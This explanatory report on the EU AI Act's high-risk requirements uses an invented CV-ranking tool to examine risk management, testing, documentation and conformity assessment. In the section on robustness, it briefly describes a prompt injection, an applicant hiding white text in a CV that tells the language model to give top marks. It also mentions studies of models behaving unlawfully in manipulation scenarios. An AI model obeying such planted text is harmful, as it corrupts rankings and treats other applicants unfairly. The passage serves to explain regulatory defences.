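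| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Take part "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |

The final Act also requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, as Parliament proposed. Like the Council's version, it limits these measures to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. "Reasonable" therefore helps determine which risks the provider must consider, but no longer qualifies the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had thought "as far as technically feasible" was practicable only if read with Parliament's other references to reasonableness, several of which the final Act omits.

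Scholars still disagree about whether providers may weigh costs under the final text. Read literally, the text requires the company to buy the CVs because it can. The legislators' refusal to write "reasonably judged" supports that reading. The opposite reading, that providers may weigh costs, relies on the word "appropriate" and on the removal of "as far as possible", which the Commission had interpreted strictly. This second reading is more plausible, because there is always another dataset to buy and the company could never stop under the literal reading. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on the final law, also calls for further guidance.

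The loss of the stakeholder clause is harder to defend. Fraser and Bello y Villarino took seriously the objection that engineers at a company with an interest in low costs should not decide how much discrimination society will tolerate, and they wanted regulators and affected groups to share in the decision. Article 9 now allows the software company to judge the 5-point gap acceptable without consulting any applicants.

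### Data, accuracy and human oversight

The risk-management measures must work together with the other requirements, some of which are more specific. The amended data rules, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against any it finds. It must also take account of the setting in which the system will be used. For example, CVs from software engineers in Dublin would be a poor basis for ranking shop assistants in rural Portugal. If a system involves no training, the data rules apply only to the test data.

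Examining data for bias can require sensitive data. The company can count men and women fairly easily, but to compare error rates by ethnic origin it needs data on applicants' origins, which the GDPR specially protects. A paragraph in Article 10 used to permit the use of such data for this purpose. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to the new Article 4a instead.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The company could declare 82.5% accuracy, but a retailer seeing only this figure would not learn how accuracy differs between men and women.

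A system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate it. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the language model to give it top marks. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the provider must also address feedback loops. The retailer mostly hires people the tool recommended, so a tool that learns from those hires will reinforce its earlier pattern of recommendations.

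*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these terms with machine learning research and examines the difficulties of applying them. It aims to inform the standards and benchmarks that are supposed to specify what the terms require. Article 15 requires the Commission only to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of such benchmarks.

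*Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively supervise them. The supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

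A recruiter can overrule the CV-ranking tool at any time, but will find the 120 suitable women whom the revised tool ranks too low only by opening CVs far down the list. The company can easily verify that an override button exists. To find out whether oversight works, it could place some strong CVs near the bottom of a ranking and count how many the recruiters find. Article 14 does not prescribe such a test.

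### Statistical tests on a defined domain

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) contains the most direct proposal for measuring performance. Like Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the three were writing about the draft Act, which they criticized for requiring a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification group that might gain from mandatory tests, though the statistical argument doesn't depend on who employed him.

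A model learns from examples, and engineers cannot work out in advance how it will behave on new ones. They have to measure it. Nessler and colleagues ask for the following:

1. A precise definition of the domain, clear enough for independent engineers to draw random samples from it. "Ranking job applicants" is too vague. "Online applications in German for shop-floor jobs at Austrian retailers" is closer.
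2. Minimum performance requirements that come from the risk analysis. The provider decides how often a given failure may happen and then builds the system to that limit.
3. A test on independent random samples that played no part in development.

The invented test doesn't meet their third condition. The engineers learned about the problem with career breaks from the 2,000 applications and then tested the revised tool on the same ones. Nessler and colleagues would reject the second result because the people who changed the tool had information about the test cases. The company needs to test the revised tool on new applications. For the same reason, they oppose fixed official test sets for certification, since developers would eventually build their systems around them.

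Sample size is another problem. Even with new applications, 400 suitable people in each group would leave a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11 points around a measured gap of 5, so the true gap could be zero or nearly twice the 6-point threshold. To bring the whole interval below the threshold with the same measured gap, recruiters would have to assess roughly 76,000 applications. Nessler and colleagues accept that testing can take a lot of work, and they allow some shortcuts, such as artificial samples, if developers can justify them mathematically. Article 9 mentions "probabilistic thresholds" but does not specify how confident the provider must be that its system meets them.

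They also reject the idea that representative training data make a model fair. Some examples influence training much more than others, so a balanced dataset can still produce an unfair model. They think regulators should test the finished model and leave the training data alone. They are right that only a test of the model can show the gap between men and women. But their conclusion goes too far, because the career-break problem came from the record of past hiring. A provider that examined that record early could have avoided the problem before any test.

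If the tool passed such a test, the company could state, with known confidence, how often it makes specific errors on a certain kind of application. The result would not cover warehouse jobs, applications from another country or next month's update. It would not show whether the recruiters who defined "suitable" were fair, or whether 6 points was the right limit. It also would not measure how well the tool resists the applicant with the white text, because random samples of ordinary CVs rarely include deliberate attacks. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge the limits for attacks, updates and changed conditions. They add that chatbots are especially hard to test, because testers can sample typical first questions but not everything a determined user might try.

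### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that anyone can run on a model, and using one is cheaper than testing each product on its own domain. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) presents the first suite of benchmarks organised around the Act. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, grouped the Act's duties under six of the seven principles in Recital 27. They left out accountability because the recital does not define it. They then translated the duties into technical requirements and chose benchmarks for those they could measure. They gave each model scores from 0 to 1 and combined them by simple averaging.

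| Principle | What the suite examined | Scores of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing, because this depends on the whole system | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Consistency when questions are reworded; resistance to attack prompts | 0.40–0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | Whether the model reproduces copyrighted books or personal data | 0.99–1.00 |
| Transparency | General ability; how well confidence matches accuracy; whether the model denies being human; watermarks | 0.46–0.71 |
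| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Stereotypes; judgements and recommendations that change with sex or other characteristics | 0.58–0.68 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Toxic text; energy used in training | 0.96–0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models had the lowest, 0.72. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that smaller models were generally weak on robustness and safety and that almost all models performed poorly on fairness. Newer models have replaced all twelve, so the scores are now most useful for judging the tests.

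Even a perfect score may be uninformative. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the available benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of them. Every model got zero for marking its output because none had a built-in watermark. Guldimann and colleagues could not measure explainability. Some of their mapping from the Act's articles to requirements is also loose. They derived a requirement of "corrigibility" from Article 7, but that article concerns changes to Annex III and imposes no duty on providers.

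A high COMPL-AI score would show that a model does well on a collection of general tests compared with other models, but not that it complies with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues disclaim any legal force and, as *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* points out, proposed no pass mark. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*, welcomed the suite as "a first step".

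The suite leaves out most of what matters for the CV-ranking tool. It tests the language model on its own, without the software company's instructions, the job descriptions or the cut-off score. One of its fairness tests checks whether a model's estimate of someone's income depends on their sex. A model could pass that test and still rank applicants lower for career breaks.

INSAIT suggested that the difficulty of benchmarking copyright and privacy pointed to a need to refine the regulation. But if a test cannot detect leaked personal data, it seems better to improve the test than to refine the regulation.

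ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the *COMPL-AI* suite. According to its repository, the second version runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and replaces some old benchmarks with harder ones. The developers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The list of supported benchmarks has nine tests of general ability, two of fairness and none of privacy.

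Benchmarks other than COMPL-AI show a similar imbalance. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risks that concern EU regulators and found that they matched poorly. They argue that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure the large-scale risks of general-purpose models.

Other tests put models into situations that raise legal questions. In June 2026 the non-profit Aithos reported that all 12 leading models it tested had failed core checks based on the AI Act and the GDPR. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the study used ten scenarios, involving matters such as manipulation and inferring emotions, and that some models broke the law in up to 93% of the cases tested. The Act imposes its duties on providers and deployers, so a model can't break it alone, but the failures are still a warning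 to any company that relies on a model to refuse unlawful requests. A pass would show only that a model behaved lawfully in those ten scenarios, so the company would still need to test the model in its own.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests language models as judges of compliance. A model wrote excerpts of technical documentation, and legal experts checked that the excerpts were plausible. The paper compares ten models' compliance ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the experts' median rating. Perfect agreement would show that a model can reproduce lawyers' opinions of written evidence, but neither the model nor the lawyers would have tested a working system.

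### Connecting technical functions to legal norms

*Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to language. Developers describe what software does, while lawyers describe what it must respect, and it is hard to translate between the two. Earlier research on the GDPR found that developers struggled to relate its requirements to technical choices. The three researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, expect the same trouble with the AI Act.

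They propose a shared vocabulary that developers would use to describe each component by its function, such as extracting data or ranking items, and to record its inputs and links to other components. The vocabulary would then connect each function to principles such as fairness or robustness, with labels for whether the function supports, harms or might affect them. In their example, a recommender system gives consistent results, which supports robustness, but relies too much on popular items, which reduces diversity.

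The map is an early design, not a working test, and it has no passing score. Di Scala and colleagues say they do not want it to serve as a "stamp of approval". A completed map would show that the developer had considered which parts of a system could affect which principles. Considering this could have helped the software company notice early that its ranking component used career breaks. But the map records the kind of effect, not its size, so the original tool, with a gap of 20 points, and the revised one, with a gap of 5, could get the same label for a negative effect on fairness.

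## What the technical documentation must contain

Before it sells the CV-ranking tool, the software company must prepare technical documentation showing how the tool meets the requirements on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 11, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, also requires the documentation to give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess whether the tool complies. The company must keep the documentation up to date.

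Annex IV lists nine items that the documentation must contain at a minimum, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The Commission can amend the list as technology changes. Makers of regulated products write a single file that covers both the AI rules and the product rules, so the lift manufacturer can describe its fault detector in the same file as the lift.

### The nine items of Annex IV

The requirements on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page vary in detail. Items 1 and 2 have eight parts each, while item 8 requires only a copy of one document.

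1. General description. The provider states the intended purpose, the version, the hardware and software the system needs, and the form in which customers receive it. It adds the instructions for use. This item identifies the product that the rest of the file is about.
2. Elements and development. The provider explains the system's logic, what it optimises for, the main design choices and any trade-offs made to meet the requirements. It describes where the training data came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them. It also covers cybersecurity, human oversight, planned changes and testing. Most of the evidence for Articles 10, 14 and 15 belongs here.
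3. Monitoring, functioning and control. The provider reports the system's limits, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable sources of harm or discrimination. This supports Articles 9, 14 and 15.
4. Performance metrics. The provider explains why its metrics suit this system, which matters for the tests under Article 9 and the accuracy level under Article 15.
5. Risk management. The provider describes in detail the process that Article 9 requires.
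6. Changes. The provider records relevant changes over the system's lifetime, so that an authority can check whether the evidence still concerns the product on sale.
7. Standards. The provider lists the harmonised standards it has applied. If it has applied none, it describes its own solutions in detail. This item can concern any of the requirements.
8. Declaration of conformity. This is the provider's formal statement that the system complies, so it is the claim that the other items should prove.
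9. Performance after sale. The provider describes how it will evaluate the system in use and includes its monitoring plan under Article 72.

A provider that can follow harmonised standards has less to write under item 7 than one that cannot. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. A company writing its technical documentation now would have to explain its own methods for managing risk, checking data and measuring accuracy.

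The annex's most demanding requirement is in item 2, which calls for "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". In the invented test, the original tool overlooked 40% of suitable women and failed. Both that report and the later one go into the file, so a reader can see that the engineers used the same 2,000 applications for both tests. The rule also gives a company some reason not to write up an experiment it expects to go badly.

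### A specimen file

The entries below are invented examples for a company that starts selling the tool after the duties begin in December 2027. The right-hand column shows what a company could write under the same heading while proving little.

| Item | Informative entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Version 2. Ranks CVs for shop-floor jobs. A recruiter decides whom to interview. Not for warehouse or office jobs. | Supports smarter hiring. |
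| 2. Development | Trained on past applications to 11 retailers. Career breaks removed after the first test. Both test reports attached. | Trained on diverse, high-quality data and extensively tested. |
| 3. Functioning | Accuracy 82.5%. Overlooks 25% of suitable men and 30% of suitable women. | Performs well across all groups. |
| 4. Metrics | Main metric: suitable applicants overlooked, because unfair exclusion is the main danger. | Accuracy is a standard industry metric. |
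| 5. Risk management | Gap between men and women: 5 points. Limit set before testing: 6. Reasons for accepting the remainder attached. | Risks were identified, mitigated and judged acceptable. |
| 6. Changes | March 2028: language model replaced. New test report attached. | Regular updates improve performance. |
| 7. Standards | No harmonised standard applied for data. Our checks are in attachment C. | Follows relevant standards and best practice. |
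| 8. Declaration | Signed copy attached. | Signed copy attached. |
| 9. After sale | Every quarter, recruiters assess 2,000 new applications without seeing the scores. We investigate if the gap exceeds 6 points. | We monitor performance and welcome feedback. |

An authority could reject a vague file, because Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance and Annex IV repeatedly requires a "detailed" description. But neither sets a minimum sample size or specifies how much detail is enough, so the authority would have to argue item by item that the file is inadequate.

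The informative entries aren't proof either. With 2,000 applications a quarter, the margin of error around the gap would be about 6 points, so the company could easily miss a rise in the gap from 5 points to 8. But an authority can work that out from the entry and demand a larger sample, whereas it can't check a promise to welcome feedback in any similar way.

### Logs and instructions for use

The technical documentation describes the tool in general. An investigator who wants to know how the tool handled a particular applicant needs its logs, the records it makes automatically as it runs. High-risk systems must be capable of logging throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the purposes of the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

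For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires the logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for recruitment tools, so the software company could log only that a ranking ran at 14:03, or it could also log the tool's version, every score and which CVs the recruiter opened. Only the fuller log would help much in a dispute, but it would also contain more personal data about applicants and recruiters.

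Deployers receive instructions for use, which under Article 13 must include the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The provider has to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". This wording allows the software company to argue that such figures are inappropriate for a recruitment tool, though it would struggle to make that case. If it succeeded, the separate figures for men and women would be available to the authority in the file but not to the retailer.

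According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and its quality-management records available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers must also keep any logs that are under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

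If an applicant complains eight months after the retailer rejected her, the software company must still have the file describing how the tool was supposed to work, but the record of how it ranked her may be gone. Keeping that record for six months is not always enough, because the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change it. For recruitment, a suitable period would at least cover the time in which a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim.

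### Who can read the file

Under Article 11, the technical documentation is meant for national authorities and notified bodies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents. The European Parliament and Council specified in the Omnibus that they should request these from the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. They keep any powers under other laws to ask the company directly.

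Outside court proceedings, the Act gives neither the retailer nor a rejected applicant a general right to see the file. The public can see the system's entry in the EU database. For a high-risk system, the entry contains the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, a short description of the data used and the operating logic, the declaration of conformity and, except in policing and migration, the instructions for use. The test reports and the risk assessment stay private. A journalist could find out that the tool is 82.5% accurate, but not that the company set its own 6-point limit or that the remaining gap is 5 points.

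Companies have good reasons to keep parts of the technical documentation secret, because training data can be valuable and an exact account of the scoring would help applicants manipulate their scores. Neither reason applies to a table of error rates for men and women. Publishing that table would do the company little harm beyond embarrassment, and would let employers compare rival products before buying one.

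### The simplified form for smaller companies

The original Act let small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies too large for that category but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that growing companies face much the same administrative burden as smaller ones and should not become subject to all the rules for large enterprises at once.

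A company that chooses the simplified route must still include all nine items in the file, but it enters them in a Commission form that notified bodies must accept. The Commission does not appear to have published this form by early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. Smaller companies cannot use the simplified route until the Commission publishes the form, because Article 11 permits no other. The legislators did set a deadline for guidance on the monitoring plan in item 9, which the Commission must publish with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

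The form's design will matter more than its length. A startup with twelve employees can rank a million CVs, so a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its tool could do. A tick-box labelled "tested for bias" would save the startup time but prove nothing. A form with spaces for the test's sample size, its date and the error rate for each group could be shorter than most written reports and give an authority more information.

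### Evidence from practice

No recruitment-software provider has yet had to produce an Annex IV file, so evidence about documentation in practice is indirect. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues held one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Their employers ranged from a company with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000, and all used AI in core business processes. The table shows how many participants raised problems that could affect an Annex IV file.

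| Problem raised | Participants, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty explaining AI models | 13 |
| Lack of AI-specific standards | 11 |
| Blind faith in third parties' compliance | 10 |
| Departments working in isolation | 10 |
| Lack of tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Lack of systematic bias testing | 6 |
| Financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance | 2 |

The result on third parties is worrying for the ranking tool because the tool depends on another company's language model. Item 2 requires the software company to explain how it used and modified outside components, but the company can't describe training data it has never seen. The amended Article 25 is meant to help by requiring the provider and its supplier to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. But if companies continue to accept suppliers' assurances without checking them, the agreement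 will only add those assurances to the documentation.

These interviews can't establish how common the problems are. McCormack and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, who would write much of item 2. The participants were also discussing trustworthy AI in general, not a file they had tried to complete. Still, these were established users of AI with dedicated governance arrangements, and smaller or less experienced companies are unlikely to find the work easier.

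A company short of time might let a language model write its technical documentation, but a plausible description of safeguards is not evidence that the company has built them. *AIReg-Bench* contains 120 plausible, model-written excerpts of technical documentation, all for fictional AI systems.

A second language model reading the file could save an authority time by catching a missing section or a contradiction, but it couldn't tell from the text whether anyone had run the tests. The authority needs to compare the signed reports with the test data or run the tests again.

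### When the system changes

Even an accurate file can go out of date, because the supplier may replace the language model every few months and the software company may retrain its ranking component more often. Updating the file is enough for small changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system must go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current deployer will use it.

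According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change such as a new operating system or software architecture "may affect" its compliance. Changing the colour of a button in the ranking tool would not make it a new system, but extending the tool from shop jobs to warehouse jobs would, because the company has defined its purpose as shop-floor recruitment.

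Replacing the language model is harder to classify. Like almost any retraining, it "may affect" compliance, but the binding definition in Article 3(23) is narrower. It covers only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee and that actually affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The company can't know whether a new model has widened the gap between men and women without testing the model, so it has to repeat the important tests even to show that it doesn't need a new assessment.

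Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in item 2 of the file. The company could write that it will retrain the tool monthly on new applications and release each version only if accuracy stays above 80% and the gap stays within 6 points on a fresh sample. An assessor can check whether that plan is safe. If the company wrote only that "the model may adapt to improve performance", and the assessor accepted it, the exemption could cover almost any later change to the tool.

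If a customer such as the retailer substantially modifies the tool, it may become the provider of the modified version and have to write its own technical file. Under the amended Article 25, the software company must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, warns that such duties can extend to companies outside the high-risk tier and calls for clearer limits. Since 2024, Article 25 has exempted a provider from the duty to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and the Omnibus kept this exemption.

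The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on substantial modification. More guidance may follow, since the Commission's guidance list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also includes substantial modification.

### When is it still the same system?

When an AI system changes, deciding whether its existing technical documentation still applies raises the question of whether it is still the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act partly answers this question. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring checks whether the system still meets it, and after a substantial modification the law treats the system as new. Ferrario finds no comparable test in the Act for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems that exist at the same time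 count as the same system.

Ferrario builds on work by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who hold that an artefact's identity depends on what people designed it to do and on the setting in which they design and use it, not on having exactly the same parts. For an AI system, Ferrario turns this into three components:

- its function, such as ranking job applicants;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness;
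- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets them over time.

A system remains the same between two dates only if all three stay the same. Two systems are the same on a given date if they share all three.

One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that assigns emergency patients high or low priority. After an outbreak changes the patient population, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations it gives. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned the changes in its documented commitments and the system's trustworthiness level did not fall.

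The other example concerns two airport identification systems from one vendor. They use the same underlying models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and much more expensive. The purchasing authority considers them equivalent and does not want to pay more. Ferrario's answer depends on whether speed is among the documented commitments for both systems and, if so, whether their overall levels are equal. This question matters little to the Act when only price is in dispute, but it matters more when a provider wants to reuse test results. If a second retailer raises the ranking tool's cut-off score to hold fewer interviews, the tool will overlook more suitable applicants, and the first retailer's error rates will no longer apply.

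The weakest part of the framework is that it combines the requirements into a single level. Suppose a provider averages accuracy with 100 minus the gap between men and women. A tool with 83.5% accuracy and a 20-point gap scores 81.75, and so does one with 68.5% accuracy and a 5-point gap. The framework would treat them as the same system, although no sensible authority would accept one tool's test results for the other. Comparing each requirement separately would avoid this. Ferrario's criterion also requires equal levels, so if it is read literally, a tool made fairer by an unplanned fix would no longer be the same system.

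One could also object that the law doesn't need a theory of identity. An authority wants to know which evidence a change has made unreliable, and that can be a matter of degree. New logging software, for example, may call for a security check without affecting the evidence about fairness. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual aid for auditors, not a validated procedure. Even if the objection is right, the framework's two practical recommendations still apply: reporting trustworthiness in a standard form that allows comparison between versions and deployments, and stating the intended purpose precisely enough to test.

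The recommendation on describing the intended purpose reveals a weakness in the Act's trigger, which depends on how specifically the company words that purpose. A company that describes its tool as ranking CVs for shop-floor jobs changes the intended purpose when it starts selling the tool for hiring nurses. If the company had written only "ranking CVs" in item 1 of the file, it could argue that the purpose had not changed.

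## Conformity assessment, standards and the CE mark

The Act leaves it to providers of recruitment software to check that their tools meet its requirements. Once the technical documentation for the CV-ranking tool is finished, the software company assesses the tool, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It can then start selling the tool without any outside body having looked at the tool or its documentation.

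### The provider's check and the outside check

Article 43 sets out two main procedures. Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk, data, oversight and accuracy. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Annex VI does not require any new tests. If the software company accepted a 5-point gap between men and women when it managed the risks, it will probably accept the gap again when it reviews its own reasons.

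Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model and its parameters. If the training data break the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, and the notified body carries out periodic audits during that time. A notified body with these powers would have had a good chance of spotting the reused applications in the invented test.

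| Type of high-risk system | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, including recruitment, education and credit | Annex VI | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | Optional |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Annex VII | Yes |
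| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to AI | Usually |
| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as aircraft and machinery | The sector's own rules | Depends on the sector |

The legislators explained in Recital 125 why most Annex III systems need no outside check. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but stand-alone AI systems posed different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This argument concerns the supply of assessors and does not show that employers' software is safer than products such as lifts, or that its makers are better judges of their own work. The argument weakens as assessors gain experience, and under Article 43 the Commission may extend outside assessment under Annex VII to the other areas by delegated act. It must first consider how well self-assessment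 has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Under the rule for biometrics, a company selling face identification must use a notified body while the standards are unfinished. Once they are complete, the company can follow them and assess itself, even though the product will be no less dangerous. If a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities goes through Annex VII, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

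### Regulated products after the Omnibus

The lift manufacturer follows the procedure in lift law, which takes in the AI requirements, so one assessment covers both the lift and its fault detector. The European Parliament and Council rewrote this part of Article 43 in 2026. The assessment must now also cover the manufacturer's quality management system for AI, which adds work, although Parliament and the Council described this change as a technical correction. The manufacturer can build the AI procedures into its existing quality system.

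Some product laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of using an outside assessor. The amended Article 43 keeps this option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Manufacturers cannot use the option for these products until such standards or specifications exist. If a regulated product also has a use listed in Annex III, its provider follows the procedure in product law.

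A notified body needs a designation for the kind of AI it assesses. A new Annex XIV sets out separate codes for regulated products, biometrics and underlying technologies, so a body approved for lifts needs another designation before it can certify face identification. The Commission publishes the list of designated bodies. Bodies already approved under product law may assess the AI in those products, provided their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence.

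The text is unclear about how long they may do so. Recital 18 of the Omnibus gives them this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, so on this reading the power would lapse six months before most manufacturers needed it. Article 43 contains no expiry date and only requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article should prevail over the recital. In that case, a body that applied on time but was still waiting for an answer could assess the lift in August 2028.

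The Omnibus also reduces duplicate checks. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people well enough to replace particular AI duties. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products and software, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### The quality management system

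Article 17 requires the provider, the company that makes the tool, to keep written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and dealings with authorities. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each.

For the software company, a useful procedure would require engineers to test each revised version on fresh applications and someone outside the development team to approve its release. This would have prevented the mistake with the 2,000 applications. But a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still release a poor product. If the procedure allows any gap below 15 points, for example, the tool can pass and still overlook far more suitable women than men.

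Article 17 lets providers scale these procedures to the size of their organisation, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. The European Parliament and Council also extended a simplified quality system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies. A twelve-person startup is unlikely to need a committee to approve a release, but it must still submit the new applications.

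### The declaration, the CE mark and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 47 and Annex V, the declaration identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists any standards the provider relied on. If the system processes personal data, as the ranking tool does, the declaration must also state that it complies with data-protection law. The person who signs must give their name and function. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, so the software company cannot blame the supplier of its language model for a false statement.

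The provider then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. For software, Article 48 allows a digital mark if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The ranking tool's mark has no number, so the retailer can tell that no notified body assessed the tool.

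Article 49 requires the software company to register itself and the tool before the first sale. Providers of critical-infrastructure systems register with national authorities instead, and entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The lift manufacturer does not have to register its detector, because this duty applies only to Annex III systems.

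### What a CE mark certifies

A 1993 European Union decision described the CE mark as a symbol that a product conforms to the required levels of protection and that the company "has undergone all the evaluation procedures" laid down by law. A company can complete those procedures and still sell something dangerous, as Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did with its breast implants.

PIP was a French manufacturer whose implants carried the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had examined the design and approved the quality system. PIP nevertheless filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a patient, the Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered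 tests on the implants. The patient argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but they did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The mark on PIP's implants therefore showed that an assessor had approved a design and a set of procedures, not that the implant in a patient's body matched the design.

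EU medical-device law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention surprise ones. Copies of a program are identical, so a software company could not easily make some of them defective, as a device manufacturer can by using bad silicone. But it could replace the language model on its server the day after the assessment, and the retailer would see the same screen and the same CE mark. The ranking tool is not assessed by a notified body at all.

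### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards supply the technical detail that the Act leaves open. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, draft it. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. The Commission then compares the finished text with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex to each standard, usually called Annex ZA, shows which clauses correspond to which provisions of the Act.

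From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as moving the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a future standard on datasets includes a method for checking that training CVs are representative, and the software company follows it. An authority that still thinks the data are poor must show that the company did not follow the standard, or that the data break the Act anyway. Without the standard, the company would have to persuade the authority that its own method was good enough.

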